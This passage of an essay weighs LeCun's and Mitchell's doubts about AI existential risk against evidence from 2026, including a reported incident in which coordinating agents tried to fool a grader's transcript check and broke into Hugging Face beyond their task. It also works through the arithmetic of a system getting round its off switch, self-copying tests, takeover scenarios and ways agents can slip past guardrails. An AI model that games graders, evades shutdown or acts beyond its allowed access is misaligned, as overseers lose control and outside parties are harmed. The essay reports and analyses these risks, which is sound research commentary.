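| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. That counts as a goal in a modest sense, because the model changed its behaviour to suit the score. The experiment cannot show whether the model sought the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues also stress that the tendency varies with context, so a model may try to satisfy the grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. A defender of the Simulators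 view could still say that training has fixed the model in one character, a test-taker, but the test-taker's actions would be just as real.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a specific weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal research prototype, not intended for release. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

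The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found it could leave messages in an internal software store that all the agents used, and it asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the next few days, roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

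*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a method for working out any flag within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they tried to fool it. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Agents agreed on signals for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a proposal. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that might help the rest.

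The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 already using the message board when the attack began to spread rapidly. They reached private databases and code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

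The investigators used another model to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. These figures are rough because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved.

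Some of the reasoning was planning in the strict sense. One agent had prepared a risky experiment to run as it submitted its answer, but removed the experiment after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the task in more than 20%. Other agents divided a long project into stages and completed all but the last. No conventional search program did the planning for them, and OpenAI had not designed the group to work together.

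The agents' world model was wrong on the most important point, though. They were trying to defeat a transcript check that OpenAI had not switched on, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out. The main apparent motive for the attack therefore rested on a mistake, and the agents' poor knowledge of the world made them more dangerous to Hugging Face.

The break-in is weaker evidence about existential danger. The agents mostly pursued a test score, rarely showed an interest in deceiving people and did not build a lasting base from which to gain control of anything larger. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal view by one of the investigators, puts the incident "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company,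 weaken its monitoring and draw in newer models, until the company and later governments depend on systems they no longer control. In late August she thought that leading agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. It is hard to tell what the "50%" measures, since the remaining steps need aims that last much longer than a test, and Cotra says the July agents were not pursuing a long-term plan. But they showed that agents can work together at a scale nobody had arranged, which her scenario would require.

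### LeCun's reply, and the word "rogue"

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

He is right about the sandboxes. Agents had already gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI wiped the store and, on 7 July, restarted its tests. Agents were exchanging messages through the store again the next day. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. It would help less with agents in ordinary use, because companies deliberately connect those to the internet.

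The claim that the agents did what they were asked is much harder to defend. Their instructions limited them to the intended weakness in the target program. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The few that considered alerting a human did not do so. LeCun could fairly reply that the agents also received requests from one another, and that one researcher told the investigators the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. He might also mean that they pursued the score they had been trained to pursue. But people who worry about loss of control have in mind systems that follow their reward when their instructions forbid it.

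This defence does not depend on language models being unable to plan. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described LeCun as arguing that they would never reach human-level reasoning and planning, which is a weaker claim than saying they cannot reason or plan at all. He still relies on some limit to what they can do. According to a Korean news report, *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI was not smart enough, and did not understand the real world well enough, to control humanity. He made an exception for mathematics and software, where he conceded that AI does more than reproduce existing knowledge. The July agents did their damage in software. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more hopeful view than his 2023 description of them as "intrinsically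 unsafe".

Mitchell objects to the way people describe these systems. In March 2026, before the break-in, she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that prominent people were wrong to call AI "devious" or "scheming", and that politicians were making policy based on such language. She did not think language models "yet" had the world models needed to deal with novelty. But she shares the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's old worry that people will trust these machines too much and hand control to them, a worry that does not depend on the machines having desires.

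Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) likewise calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though it also covers researchers' growing concern and their calls for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, still uses the word. It released a podcast with him on 13 November titled *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepts the word "in some sense" in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). He compares the agents to a program that damages a file system before anyone can stop it, and to old computer viruses that may still be circulating on the internet, without attributing hidden desires to them.

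## Which kinds of catastrophe need a planning machine

LeCun and Mitchell's second premise is that a system that cannot plan cannot be an existential threat. Whether this is true depends on how the catastrophe happens, because Tegmark's three routes (rogue AI, misuse and competition) require very different capabilities from the AI.

### Loss of control

A little arithmetic shows why a machine might resist its operators. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. It can prevent this, say by copying itself to another computer, at a cost of 0.02. Its expected scores are:

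do nothing about the switch: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

get round the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

A system that picks the option with the higher number will get around its off switch, without needing any wish to survive. The calculation gives the same result for almost any task, so staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal, meaning one that is useful for almost any final goal.

If the designers subtract 0.5 for interfering with the switch, getting round it scores only 0.48, so the system does better by leaving it alone, which scores 0.90. But the penalty works only if the system recognises the act as forbidden. If the system assigns a probability q to the penalty applying, the act scores 0.98 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.90 whenever q is below 0.16. A system that classes the copy as a routine backup could easily assign a q that low.

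Planning matters here because the system has to predict what each option leads to and compare the results. But the comparison may have happened during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chess network that proposes a good move instantly, without searching, because training has given it a kind of implicit planning. A system that scored better in training whenever it avoided interruptions could likewise learn a habit of avoiding them. Bengio suggests in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that imitation may add to this, since human writing is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. So a system could resist shutdown without planning in the strict sense. It is harder to see how a habit alone would defeat people determined to stop it, because they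 would keep doing things the training had not covered.

Beyond the switch, Bengio argues in the 2025 paper that a system wanting to be certain of survival would have to end its dependence on people, and would do best to hide its aims while it was weaker than them. It would keep any bargain only until it could win. It would not need robots at first, since it could pay people, influence leaders or break into infrastructure, and the head of an organisation can already work entirely remotely. If that is right, LeCun's point that language models don't understand the physical world is less reassuring than it seems.

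Hinton gives a shorter version of the argument. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, that an intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". Egan's *Godfather of AI*, a CNN report from August 2026, reports Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity as 10% to 20%. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says it is crazy to be sure either that all will be well or that AI will take over.

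His favourite evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. In a 2025 lecture Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. In April 2026 an essay in Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered, which set the penalty in the sum above to zero. They had also planted an email that explained how it might copy itself. The model still had to get from "promote renewable energy" to "avoid replacement", so the test shows that a model can take that step, but gives little evidence of how often one would in ordinary use. The essay concluded that people need not fear such behaviour unless they ask for it. That conclusion now looks wrong, because Egan reports that in August Britain's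 AI Security Institute described an Anthropic model that, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He told The Hub that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, and that the cleverest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because the system in the example has no wish to dominate either. His better answer is his guardrails, which serve as the penalty.

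Mitchell raised a more relevant objection when she told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not try to gather the world's resources and make sure that nobody can interfere. She is right about coffee. Preventing interruption is worthwhile only when the chance of interruption, times the value of finishing, outweighs the effort of preventing it, and people fetching coffee are rarely interrupted. People also have scruples, which work like the penalty. The subgoal therefore depends on more than intelligence. It becomes likely when a task is long and valuable, interruption is a real possibility, prevention takes little effort and nothing else weighs against it. For software that can copy itself in seconds, prevention may take very little effort.

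### Misuse

A person who already has a plan needs much less from the AI. Reliable answers to technical questions might be enough, and to give them the AI needs accurate knowledge of how the relevant part of the world works, but no goal or plan of its own. Bengio told The Hub that misuse was almost certain once AI smarter than people became easy to obtain, because some users would have bad intentions or misunderstand what they were using.

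Biological weapons are the usual example, and the best measurement so far is fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling these tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Because the trial tested only beginners using models from the middle of 2025, it does not rule out greater help from newer models, or for people who already have training.

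The result fits Mitchell's claim that anyone who wants to destroy humanity must get through many layers of difficulty, since hands-on work is one layer that text does not remove. She doubted that AI added a special threat to those that existing technologies already pose. But better AI or cheaper laboratory services could change how much protection these layers give, and that protection does not depend on whether the AI can plan.

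LeCun expected defenders to have the more powerful AI, as on social media, where companies use it to find and remove terrorist propaganda. Hinton rejects this reasoning, at least for cyberattacks, because "the attacker only needs to be successful once" and the defender has to succeed every time. LeCun's own formula for errors in language models gives defenders who stop each attack with 99% probability only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred independent attacks in a row. A filter that misses 1% of propaganda posts is still useful, but missing 1% of attempts to start a pandemic would be a disaster unless vaccines and other measures could contain an outbreak. LeCun's argument also assumes that the defenders' more powerful AI will do what they want, which is the question in dispute on the first route.

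### Handing over control

The third route is a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, which requires neither a rebellious machine nor a malicious person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on institutions by striking, emigrating or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and those that keep people in charge for its own sake lose out to competitors that don't. The changes also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn their money with few workers can spend it on shaping the law, and a state that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to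 listen to its citizens. States with large oil revenues are a partial precedent.

People might keep the right to vote while their votes change less and less. If they could no longer reverse this loss of influence, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died.

Mitchell objected that AI would not soon replace people in every role. The agents of 2026 have made that forecast less certain, and the mechanism only requires institutions to need people much less than they do now. Her doubts and LeCun's point about the physical world still carry some weight, since a government that cannot automate the work of its soldiers, nurses and electricians still depends on them. This route does require very capable AI, probably including AI that plans well enough to run a company, but it doesn't require a machine that plans to take control.

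People may also give a machine more control than it is competent to handle. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that an AI system with access to a person's bank account "could still have catastrophic effects" even if it was only role-playing.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has warned of this kind of danger. In a June 2025 essay he argued that language models fail to form robust models of the world, citing their illegal moves in chess. He had also told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed a dedicated regulator and safety reviews before wide release. In an essay from that spring, he wrote that in the near term he was less worried about superintelligence than about "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and has access to the outside world. He imagined terrorists using language models to help bring about a nuclear war or a pandemic worse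 than COVID-19, though he thought humanity might well survive. For Marcus, then, the lack of a world model is one reason to regulate AI. His example supports the claim that AI can be dangerous without planning, but gives only tentative support to the claim that such AI can be an existential threat.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio thinks agency is the ability to worry about. The 2025 paper treats it as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and its affordances (the range of things it can do). A completely paralysed person, for example, can be brilliant and have no affordances. Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, including a world model, and removes the goals. It would explain observations and assign probabilities to answers, somewhat like an idealised scientist with no stake in the result. People could use it for research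 or as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do.

The system's developers would first process the training text so that the system does not pick up human aims along with human knowledge. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), if a company states that its product is safe, the training data record that the company said this. The central component, the Predictor, must separately use all the evidence to assign a probability that the product is safe.

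The training also has to be "consequence-invariant". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define this as training that never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The Predictor can forecast that an announcement will cause a bank run, but no step in its training favours forecasts because they cause or prevent bank runs. This requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, the method behind today's agents.

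Before the system releases an answer or lets another agent act, the guardrail compares the chance of harm with the chance if the system did nothing. It blocks the action if the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), rise by more than a set threshold. For example, an action that raises the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the log-odds by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

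Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability of this, under stated assumptions:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors that fit the training data about equally well. C is the most that training can multiply that fraction by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. R is expected to be small because a major catastrophe would require many false reports of safety that all agree with one another, and random errors seldom agree like that.

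The strength of the proof's guarantee depends on the values of C and R, which nobody has measured for a real system. A single gap in the Predictor's knowledge could also cause many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from the guarantee, along with hazards that the training data do not reveal. They also describe what processing the training text must achieve, but they do not give a finished method.

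A more basic objection is that a predictor without goals is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. An honest Predictor would then have to report that bypassing the off switch raises the chance of success from 90% to almost 100%. The 2025 paper concedes this and relies on guardrails, security and law to stop people from using a predictor this way. The 2026 paper adds that any agency would be in separate software that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking its actions, but its proof does not cover the safety of that software.

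That is an improvement over an agent whose goals lie somewhere in its weights, provided the guardrail stays on. Even then, an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will tend to find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that proposes a thousand different harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The commercial pressure that turned tool AI into agents would also apply to this tool.

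### Byrnes's objection to LeCun's design

LeCun's objective-driven AI has both a world model and goals, so its safety depends on the cost functions it minimizes. His 2022 position paper divides these into a fixed part, which engineers write, and a "critic", which learns to predict future values of the fixed part. The fixed part could make a robot "feel good" when it has a full battery, meets something new, influences the world or perceives joy in people nearby.

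Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2023 that this plan has an unsolved technical problem, because nobody knows how to write fixed costs that would make such a machine care about people. He argued that drives like curiosity and influence would by default produce a machine that pursued its own interests with little regard for people. A cost for hitting a child is fairly easy to write because sensors can detect a collision, but a cost that tracks joy is much harder. One based on smiling faces would reward the machine for making people happy, but also for looking at photographs of smiles, and a planner searches for whichever actions have the lowest cost. The machine's critic is another weak point, because its predictions may be wrong in situations unlike those it learned from.

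LeCun's plan to test simple machines first should catch faults that show up early, such as a preference for photographs. It is less convincing for the case Bengio worries about, a machine clever enough to behave well during testing because that serves its goal. Bengio's guardrail also depends on recognising harm, but nothing in the Predictor's training would reward it for missing harm.

### What AMI Labs and LawZero have built

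Neither design exists yet as a finished system. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) and *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026). Tech Times adds that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the kind of prediction he wants models to learn, but also found current world models brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" but would not discuss product plans, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a machine-made summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine with partners.

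Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million more. So far its main published result is the mathematical safety argument. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* says the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and that a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude could come later. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.
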